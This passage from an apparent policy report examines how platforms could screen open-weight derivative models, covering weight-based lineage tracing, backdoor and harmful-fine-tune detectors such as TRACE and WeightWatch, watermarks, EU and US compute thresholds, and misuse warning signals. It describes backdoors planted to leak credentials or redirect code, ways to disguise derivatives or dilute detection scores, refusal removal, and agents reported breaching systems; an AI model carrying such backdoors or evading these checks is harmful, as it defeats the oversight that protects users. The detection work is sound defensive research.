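### Should platforms be the main checkpoint?

Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms the natural place for access controls, because a developer no longer decides who gets a model once its weights are public. They expect identity checks and monitoring of use to shift to platforms and to the businesses that deploy models. A platform can also compare a derivative with its base model, reuse one result for hundreds of copies and keep the test questions secret, all of which are hard for a three-person team.

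Cost is the most obvious objection to screening. The automated stages look affordable for a large company, and money should be less of a constraint for Hugging Face after its purchase by Nvidia, which Stokel-Walker mentions. Expert evaluations are a bigger problem because qualified evaluators are scarce as well as expensive. Smaller platforms would probably have to rely on a shared evaluator. If Hugging Face were the only platform paying for screening, its competitors would gain an advantage by publishing models without delay.

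Screening could also hinder legitimate work. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's open release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Courts and security teams have good reasons to want models that don't refuse. 10a Labs judged 25% of the GitHub applications to be explicitly malicious and the other 75% to have possible legitimate uses. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how abliteration works, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether platforms should host the results.

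These concerns are a better argument against automatic removal than against testing. A platform that flags a model could let verified researchers download it while experts finish their evaluation. It should also give uploaders a quick way to appeal, since most of those it delays will have done nothing wrong.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models alone moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. The Civitai case supports this, although those models moved to another large public site where a journalist could find them. If strict screening drove determined attackers to private servers, researchers would lose sight of them.

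But moving a model elsewhere takes effort, and a model on an obscure server will usually reach fewer people. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the result to everyone. Platforms could reduce casual access even if they can't stop a capable group from building its own model.

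Screening is least likely to drive developers to another platform when the danger is accidental. The biotechnology team would have no reason to hide its base model or misdescribe its forty thousand papers. Given those details, the platform would run the automated questions on the model, and it would bring in an expert if the model clearly outperformed its base model in virology. The team might resent a delay of several weeks but would probably wait.

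## What can a model's weights reveal without running it?

A platform that screens models with test questions has to run every model, and a model trained to underperform can pass undetected. Some researchers instead examine the weights for evidence of where a model came from and what its makers trained it to do. Most of their methods start from the weight difference, the derivative model's weights minus the base model's, so the examiner first has to know the base model.

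### Finding the base model

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about their parents, the models they were derived from. They developed a way to reconstruct family trees from the weights alone.

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model's weights are closer to its parent's than to a cousin's. Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between each pair of models, averaged over their layers. In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of parent-to-child links separating two models. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, they use the rank of the weight difference, which counts the independent patterns of change. A rank-16 adapter can change a matrix by at most rank 16, while two models fine-tuned from the same parent with separate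 rank-16 adapters can differ by up to rank 32, so the parent is closer than the sibling.

The distance between two models' weights can't show which model came first. To determine the order, the method measures how many extreme values the weights contain, which tends to rise during original training and fall during fine-tuning. Suppose models X and Y are 3 units apart, Y and Z are 2 apart, and X and Z are 4 apart. The shortest links that connect all three are X–Y and Y–Z. If X has the most extreme values, it is probably the original, with Y fine-tuned from X and Z from Y. The method assumes that all models in a family share an architecture and that each has only one parent, so it can't represent a merge.

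An examiner also has to decide how much similarity is enough to suggest that one model was derived from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that people argued about that number for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

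*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn the similarity between two models into a probability. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change its output. Models trained from different random starting points would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. The Stanford researchers therefore measure how similar two models are, shuffle the units of one, and measure again. If the models are independent and the shuffle is repeated 99 times, the original pair has only a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar than every shuffled pair.

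A faster version of this test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture. These included pairs with Llemma, a Llama 2 derivative trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

Bin Adil and Aamir combined several methods for tracing a model's lineage in a free tool. It samples 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of downloading all 15 GB, takes about two minutes and needs no graphics chip. In a test on real models, it found the right parent in all 13 cases, with no false alarms. At two minutes per model, 100 machines could check the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in about 40 days, though larger models would take longer. A platform could then apply a base model's test result to derivatives whose uploaders never named that base model.

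### What compression, merging and distillation do to the evidence

Storing weights with fewer bits changes each number only a little. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a 4-bit copy of it, where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction. The similarity for an unrelated model was 0.003.

Removing weights disrupts this measure more. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that it found almost no similarity between Llama-2-7B and its pruned versions, probably because the remaining weights no longer line up with the original ones. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem with another test that matches up the hidden units before comparing them. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

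A merge's weights are close to a weighted sum of its parents' weights, so an examiner can often work out which models were merged and in what proportions. In the earlier two-weight example, the average of A and B differed from the base model by 0.3 and −0.5. Half of A's change (0.6, 0) plus half of B's (0, −1.0) reproduces that exactly. Bin Adil and Aamir do the same calculation with about half a million sampled weights for each type of layer. On one public merge, they recovered the proportions to within 0.011. However, the true parents have to be among the candidates the examiner compares. If someone merges a public chat model with their own unpublished virology model, the examiner has nothing to match the virology part against.

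Comparing weights cannot trace a distilled model to its teacher, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. The tests by Zhu and colleagues treat a student and teacher as independent. If the student started from a public base model, an examiner can identify that base but learns nothing about the teacher, which may be the source of the dangerous ability.

### Watermarks

A developer can make its models easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies them. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off a watermark that the text-generating software adds, so an open-weight model's watermark has to be in its weights. An examiner can read some of these watermarks directly from the weights, but has to run the model to detect others in its output.

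Compression hardly affects current watermarks. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports no visible difference in detection between 4-bit and 8-bit copies, and finds that watermarks also survive pruning. Fine-tuning, however, removed the watermarks in those tests. With newer methods, the loss may be partial. *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after training on instructions, a watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions.

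Merging a marked model with unmarked ones dilutes the mark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a way to train a watermark that survives merging better. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports an identifying pattern of responses that survived four merging methods in three model families, even when the marked model supplied only 40% of the mixture. The effect of distillation is harder to predict. A pattern stored only in the teacher's weights can't pass to the student, but one that appears in the teacher's text might if the student learns to imitate it.

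*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that developers have to insert watermarks in advance, so watermarks can't help with models already in circulation. Even a permanent watermark would only identify the base model. The biotechnology team's derivative would carry the same watermark whether or not its training had added dangerous knowledge.

### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Once the base model is known, an examiner can subtract its weights and study what remains. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, introduced a method called WeightWatch for doing this. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by:

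change in output = (W after − W before) × a

The difference between a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning has millions of numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks this difference into directions and ranks them by strength. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer, on the theory that these correspond to the main behaviours fine-tuning added.

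The researchers can find the directions from the weights alone, but they have to run the model to learn what the directions mean. They feed it ordinary conversations and record how strongly its activations align with each direction. They then flag any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

WeightWatch was tested on models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts and fewer than 1% of responses to ordinary prompts. It caught 67% in the remaining set-up, where the trigger words were common in ordinary conversation.

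Zhong and Raghunathan also examined Zephyr-RMU, a model whose makers had tried to remove its hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. WeightWatch flagged only 36% of the model's responses on the removed topics. But the researchers recovered 77% of its original performance on the WMDP biology questions and 39% on the cyber questions by adjusting its internal signals along the directions they had found. A weight difference can therefore show where someone has suppressed a dangerous ability. In this case the researchers knew what to look for, and they had to run the model on the test questions to learn how much of the ability had come back.

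When the researchers didn't know what to look for, they ran a million conversations through chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. A language model then described the conversations that matched each direction most and least strongly. About 2.3% of Qwen's directions involved emoji, far more than for the other two. In a separate check, Qwen used emoji in half its responses, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. This approach could reveal that a derivative model's training had concentrated on virology, but only if the sample conversations included some virology.

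### Scoring a fine-tune for harmful training

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, TRACE, which gives each derivative a single score for how much its fine-tuning resembles training to comply with harmful requests. TRACE needs the weights of the derivative and its base model, but no test prompts or knowledge of the derivative's training data.

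The examiner first fine-tunes many reference copies of the base model, some to answer harmful requests, some to refuse them, and others to do harmless tasks such as maths and coding. Averaging the weight differences within each group gives three prototypes. The examiner then averages the refusal and harmless-task prototypes into a single non-harmful one.

Next, the examiner finds the mixture of the two remaining prototypes that comes closest to the unknown derivative's weight difference:

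weight difference ≈ h × (harmful prototype) + n × (non-harmful prototype)

The coefficients h and n can't be negative. The score is the harmful share of the total:

TRACE score = h ÷ (h + n)

If the best fit has h = 0.6 and n = 0.2, the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The scale varies between base models, so this score doesn't mean that 75% of the training examples were harmful. Coefficients of 0.06 and 0.02 would also give 0.75, even though the prototypes would account for very little of the change. An examiner should therefore check how well the mixture fits before trusting the score of a derivative trained mainly on something else, such as virology papers.

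To test the method, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters into 760 derivatives, using training mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% harmful examples. Within each base model's family, the rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the TRACE score was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means identical rankings.

Several controls support this interpretation of the score. When two models were trained on the same harmful prompts, one to comply and the other to refuse, the one trained to comply scored higher, so the score reflects more than the presence of dangerous subjects in the training data. Making the dataset four times larger while keeping the same harmful share changed the score by less than 0.02 on average. Longer training made the weight differences much larger, but in most cases harmless fine-tunes still didn't look harmful. Differences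 in the length of the training texts didn't explain the result.

The researchers then compared TRACE with five other methods in four settings. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen harmful fine-tune scores higher than a randomly chosen non-harmful one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | Same data sources as the references | Same prompts, comply or refuse | A different harmful dataset | Entirely new data |
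|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Size of the weight difference | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| CANARY, which runs the model | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| WeightWatch, adapted | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The comparison somewhat favors TRACE, since PEFTGuard is a backdoor detector and WeightWatch is mainly used to monitor a model as it runs. Still, TRACE could separate derivatives with only 5% harmful training from harmless ones almost perfectly (0.995). It also worked when the references were trained with LoRA and the unknown derivative was fully fine-tuned. Four to eight references of each kind were enough for a reliable score, so a platform could prepare 12 to 24 small fine-tunes per base model and reuse them for every derivative.

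TRACE did badly on changes that its references didn't cover. It scored 0.23, worse than guessing, on models with a backdoor that triggered toxic answers. Adding examples of that backdoor to the references raised the score to 0.72. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and used models of up to 32 billion parameters. They leave reinforcement learning and training in several stages to future work.

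### Looking for hidden triggers

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) tests using a language model to interpret weight changes. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and writes a one-page summary of the words that the change affects most. GPT-6 Astra reads the summary and a short brief on what the fine-tuning should have changed, then estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover.

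Bulut planted a backdoor in copies of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model that writes code. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the code these models wrote sent its web requests to a different address. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). At 100,000 uploads a month, that rate would produce about 2,200 false alarms.

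The method caught none of the 48 LoRA adapters. It also missed all 12 models with a backdoor that changed one character of the address. Bulut couldn't show that Astra did better than a simple script reading the same page. Running the models on six ordinary tasks and giving Astra a summary of the differences worked better, catching 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. Anyone who can safely run a derivative should therefore do so, even if they also examine its weights.

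In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried a cruder comparison. They trained agents to leak a user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, and trained benign versions the same way but without the poisoned examples. They measured how much each model's weights differed from the base model's, using a statistic that ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Benign fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune | Ratio |
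|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models drifted further than the benign ones at both sizes, even after the same number of training steps. But the benign 8-billion-parameter model drifted more than the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so an examiner can't use one cut-off for every model and has to train a benign version for comparison. That requires knowing the suspect model's training recipe, which an uploader could lie about. Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test how much a wrong recipe would matter. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic records that could let an honest developer prove how it trained a model, though a malicious one could decline to provide them.

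### Why a training aim doesn't reveal a capability

None of these methods estimates how well a derivative can troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a network. TRACE measures training towards compliance. Bao and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 between its scores and the success rate of attacks designed to get harmful answers. Those attacks test whether a model will answer, which a platform can also find out with a simple refusal test. The backdoor detectors look for hidden behaviour, and none of the backdoors in these experiments concealed a scientific skill.

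The biotechnology team's model is hard to assess because its training looks harmless and was meant to be. Lineage tools could identify its base model. TRACE would find little because the forty thousand papers contain no examples of complying with harmful requests. A reviewer like Bulut's would compare the change with the team's description, "improved for biology questions", which would also cover a gain in virology. WeightWatch might find directions related to viruses, but they would show the subject of the training, not how much the model had learned.

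A model can train on a subject without becoming good at it. Zhong and Raghunathan found that 5% to 8% of the OLMo training examples they sampled involved maths, yet OLMo solved only 8.5% of the GSM8K maths problems. They suggest that having relevant data may not be enough to change what a model does. A model can also gain skill in a subject that its new training data doesn't cover. After training on data that contained no viruses, the filtered protein model described earlier regained some of its ability to make predictions about them.

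The size of the weight difference is also a poor guide to capability gains. Fine-tuning on biology papers could change many weights even if the papers contain nothing new to the base model, and a small change might restore a suppressed ability.

A version of TRACE for capabilities may be possible. Horwitz and colleagues mention earlier research that predicts a model's performance from its weights, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) argues for mapping the origins and abilities of whole populations of models. An evaluator could fine-tune forty copies of a base model on different amounts of virology text, measure each copy's gain on a private test, and look for patterns in the weight differences that predict the gain. If the evaluator found such a pattern, they could use it to estimate gains in thousands of other derivatives of that base without repeating the expensive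 test on each one.

This would mean deliberately making some dangerous models and keeping them secure. The prediction might also fail for derivatives trained on different material or by different methods, so the evaluator would have to check it on other people's fine-tunes, including harmless biology models, before using it to clear any model.

### When someone hides the evidence

Someone who wants to disguise a derivative can reorder its hidden units without changing its answers. Subtracting the base model's weights then compares units that don't correspond, so the difference is meaningless. An examiner can undo this by matching up the units, and the matching test by Zhu and colleagues worked even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. Bin Adil and Aamir also record some measurements that reordering doesn't affect. If a model matches a base on those measurements but not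 in a direct comparison, the mismatch is suspicious. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their tool would stop a determined attacker, because other researchers have defeated fingerprints that once seemed robust.

A fine-tuner could also try to lower a TRACE score by adding harmless examples. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the same number of harmful examples always produced a lower score when they made up a smaller share of the training data. But TRACE still worked well when that share was 5%, so the fine-tuner would need to add a lot of harmless data, which might undo some of the compliance training.

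An unknown base model is a more serious obstacle. It may be private, or the derivative's maker may have trained it from scratch on a stronger model's outputs. Zhong and Raghunathan tried analysing a derivative's weights without subtracting a base model's, and detection ranged from perfect to almost random, depending on the model. An examiner could subtract the weights of a more distant public ancestor instead, but the difference would include every change since that ancestor, and the virology training might be a small part of it.

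The biotechnology team's derivative would be much easier to trace. Even if the team left the model's page blank, a platform could identify the base model in minutes and might find that the fine-tuning focused on viruses. An expert would still have to run the model to learn whether it had become more capable.

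## What could give warning when nobody has tested the model?

Experts will never test most derivatives, so any warning about them has to come from other evidence, such as the amount of computing used to modify the model or signs that someone has used it in an attack.

### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever puts it on the European market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, considers that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.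 The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats that figure.

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token, which in many large models is only a fraction of the total. The six is made up of about two operations to process the token and four to work out how to adjust each weight. For a model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the rule gives:

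original training = 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

one third of that = 3 × 10²⁴ operations

fine-tuning on 100 million tokens = 6 × 50 billion × 100 million = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The fine-tuning is 100,000 times too small to count. The biotechnology team's forty thousand papers might come to 300 million tokens, and fine-tuning on them would still be more than 30,000 times too small.

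To reach a third, a modifier would have to train this model on 10 trillion tokens. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the training would take more than 800,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $2 million at $2.50 an hour, and probably at least twice as much in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed. An adversary with $1 million for compute, the minimum that OpenAI assumed in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, couldn't afford this.

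The rule catches projects on the scale of training a new model, but a project of that size may be harmless, such as teaching a model several new languages.

The rule misses changes that need little computing, which can matter most. Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered protein model's general performance on viral sequences for $47 to $79. Merging two specialist models or editing out refusals takes little or no training. On a plain reading, the rule also misses gradual change. If five people in turn each add a tenth of the original computing, none of them passes the one-third threshold, but together they add half.

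Models of proteins and genomes may fall outside these rules. The Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, which a model that writes DNA sequences does not do.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original counts as having systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the model in the example falls just below that. Unless the Commission had designated it as having systemic risk, the threshold for a modifier who didn't know its training compute would be about 3.3 × 10²² rather than 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would still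 use about 1,100 times less compute than the lower threshold.

### Why the Commission chose computing

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. It chose compute because this measure combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It made the threshold relative to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. In the example, model size cancels out, so the comparison is between 10 trillion and 30 trillion tokens.

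It also reasoned that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That implies the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, but very few developers of open-weight models have reported the worst-case fine-tuning tests that would let them do so.

The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking. In the FAQ, it presents the high threshold as an advantage because it lets most people build on existing models without taking on a provider's obligations.

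This is a sensible way to decide who has to produce documentation, but it gives poor warning of dangerous capabilities. A modifier who crosses the threshold must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, though an open-source licence can remove the duty to document. If the original model already counted as having systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the new model and report serious incidents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but that doesn't help with modifiers who never become providers.

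The guidelines aren't binding, and the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying principle is about significant changes in capability or risk, so the Commission could in theory apply it to a $50 fine-tune that restored a model's knowledge of virology. The Commission would first have to find out that the model existed and what it could do.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The statute's definitions, as published by Counsel Stack, count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer toward that total. But a developer is a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing itself. If the biotechnology team fine-tuned a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the team wouldn't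 be a frontier developer, even though the result might count as a frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the law, argues that it should be clearer about third-party modifications.

New York came closer to covering derivatives, because an earlier version of its RAISE Act applied to models distilled from a frontier model. The law firm Cooley reports in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that legislators dropped this clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

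The distillation clause would have been a rare legal trigger based on how someone made a model rather than how much computing they used. Training a student model can take a tiny fraction of the computing used to train its teacher. Under the final wording, the student's maker has no duties unless the student's own training passes 10²⁶ operations.

### Signals from people's use of a model

Developers can't monitor what people do with a downloaded model. Tse and colleagues cite *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, on this point, and say that methods for monitoring open-weight models are underdeveloped. Developers can still use indirect signals, which Tse and colleagues expect to reveal some kinds of misuse but not to make up for the lack of direct monitoring. The table compares four of these signals.

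| Signal | Who sees it first | When it arrives | Can anyone trace it to one derivative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Victims and investigators | After harm, sometimes months later | Only if investigators recover the weights or a record of their use |
| Threat intelligence | Security companies, police, intelligence agencies and researchers | Before an attack if someone advertises a tool, otherwise after | Sometimes, if a seller names the model or police seize it |
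| Abuse of a closed service | The company that runs the service | Possibly before any harm | Rarely |
| Government test | The institute that runs it | Usually weeks or months after release | Yes, but only for the model tested |

Incident-reporting laws mostly place the duty on the original developers, who see the least of derivative models. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, while New York gives them 72 hours from determining that one has occurred. If an open-weight model were modified by a stranger and used in an attack, its developer would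 probably learn of it from the police or the news.

Shortening the reporting deadline wouldn't help much, because most of the delay comes earlier. Suppose someone uploads a dangerous derivative on 1 January, an attacker uses it in July, and investigators connect the two on 1 September. At 200 downloads a week, people have downloaded it about 6,900 times by then. A 15-day deadline would allow about 430 more downloads and a 72-hour deadline about 90, so the shorter deadline would prevent less than 5% of the total.

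Closed models leave much better evidence than open-weight derivatives. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems, according to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). Those companies could search their logs to work out which model had done what, but someone who runs a derivative on a private computer can delete the logs.

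The text or code a model produces may not identify the model, because users can often switch off or remove a watermark. If police seize a computer that holds the weights, they can compare the file with public uploads, but if they have only a piece of malware, they may not be able to tell that AI wrote it.

### How threat intelligence reaches investigators

Evidence about AI use can emerge slowly, as a study of Boko Haram illustrates. Ingram's *the handler was the app* describes the study, which Antonia Juelich published in July 2026 and based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. One commander asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the trenches around Nigerian military bases. It gave him steps, his mechanics tuned the bikes, and the fighters took a base after practising the jumps.

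Researchers learned of this from people who had left the groups. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes Boko Haram as having integrated AI into combat and daily operations. That is good evidence that armed groups use AI, but the trench episode involved an ordinary engineering question and gives no sign that anyone had modified a model. A former fighter might also know the name of an app but not which model it used.

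Advertisements can provide an earlier lead. Sellers of hacking tools need customers, and some name the model they have modified, as the uploader of the "offensive cyber" version of GLM-5.3 did. But sellers have reason to exaggerate, so an analyst would still have to test the model. Advertisements also won't reveal tools that people build for their own use and don't advertise.

### What closed services and institutes can see

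A company that runs a closed model can see when many customers start asking about the same dangerous step, or when someone stops asking after repeated refusals. Tse and colleagues suggest using such patterns to infer how people misuse open-weight models. But if a customer tries three times to get help with a pathogen and then leaves, the company can't tell whether that person gave up, found the answer in a textbook or downloaded an uncensored model.

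These patterns can help evaluators choose which skills to test in derivatives. The patterns may be misleading, though, because people with something to hide may avoid closed services from the start.

Distillation can sometimes give warning, because a student model needs many answers from its teacher. If the teacher is a closed model, its owner could notice the requests before the student exists. But in the chemical-weapons study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the useful training data came from the stronger model's harmless outputs, so the subject of the requests alone might not reveal the project's purpose.

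Government institutes can give the clearest warning about a particular model, because they know which weights they tested. AISI, for example, published cyber results in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, which had come out in June. If the institutes find that a base model is dangerous, the result applies to nearly all its working derivatives, but they can't detect a gain that someone adds later by testing the base model. They would also have no reason to choose the biotechnology team's derivative from everything uploaded that month.

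Other groups also test models in public, but many of their results concern whether models refuse harmful requests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that almost a third of the responses in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot gave meaningful help to would-be terrorists. That figure depends on refusals as well as ability, so it is weak evidence of what a modified copy could do.

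The best use of the institutes' time may be to follow up other signals. If a security company found three criminal groups using the same obscure derivative, an institute could compare it with its base model within days. The company would have to share the file, and the institute would have to keep some staff free for urgent tests.

### When an attack is the first warning

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, starts from that possibility and works backwards to the likely causes. Casper, Juelich and two co-authors examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and make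 nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack.

They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Casper told Pazzanese they chose these figures partly because some frontier AI laws use them to define critical incidents or risks. Casper expects the model involved to be either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

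That forecast is plausible, but it covers a wide range of cases. An attacker might use an open-weight model as released, a copy with its refusals removed, or a derivative with new capabilities, and each would point to a different mistake. In the first case, the developer released a model that was already dangerous and did not refuse harmful requests. In the second, the developer may have relied on refusals that anyone could remove. In the third, the developer's tests might have been sound, and the platform that distributed the derivative would have had the last good chance to catch the new capabilities. A government that had tested only the base model would also have missed them.

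Investigators would need the weights to tell these cases apart. If the attacker had destroyed them, investigators might never learn whether the model was a derivative, and governments could respond to the wrong mistake. Investigators should therefore preserve any seized model and test it against its base from the first day.

### Who would receive a warning

Suppose a university virologist tries the biotechnology team's derivative and finds that it gives expert advice on recovering a virus. Nobody has misused it yet, and the official channels deal mainly with incidents, so they don't suit this discovery well. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. New York is creating an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, according to the National Law Review, but the law isn't yet in force. The virologist could use Hugging Face's reporting button, but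 that would open a public discussion of the hazard.

The EU has one route that doesn't depend on an incident. A scientific panel that advises the Commission can send it a qualified alert about a model, and the Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a small derivative that is exceptional only at virology might not qualify.

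AISI or CAISI could probably test the model before a regulator could classify it. If either confirmed the danger, it would then have to persuade Hugging Face to remove the model's page. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early-warning and incident-response arrangements across the open-weight ecosystem. To be useful in this case, these would need a private contact at each large platform and an agreed evaluator. A report should include the exact file, its base model and the test that caused concern, so that the evaluator can repeat the test without searching for the model.

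### What they could still do

Tse and colleagues say that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, mitigation has to shift from the developer to the wider ecosystem. Removing the model's main page would slow new downloads, and the platform could look for exact copies and declared descendants. The platform might also have records of which accounts downloaded the file, which could help investigators later.

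The base model's developer can't recall released weights, but it can find out whether the same training would make its next model dangerous and, if so, delay its release. Other developers would need the same information. A platform could also look more closely at other derivatives trained on similar data, since other teams might already have made the same accidental discovery.

Defenders can do more with a warning about a cyber model than with one about a biological model. If a derivative is good at exploiting a particular kind of flaw, software companies can search for that flaw and speed up their updates, and each installed update permanently removes a target. Biological defences take longer to build. Synthesis companies could check whether their screening catches the DNA orders that the model designs, and health agencies could watch for the pathogen, but people would still be vulnerable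 to the disease.

Anyone who issues a warning also has to decide whether to make it public. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish once a fix is available. A derivative has no equivalent fix, and attackers would learn from a public warning which file to look for. But without a public warning, people who downloaded the model for harmless work wouldn't know to delete it or stop sharing it.

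The virologist should first warn the biotechnology team and Hugging Face, who could take the model's page down within hours. Synthesis companies could then test their screening while few people knew about the model. The team could privately ask known users to delete their copies, though it couldn't check that they had.
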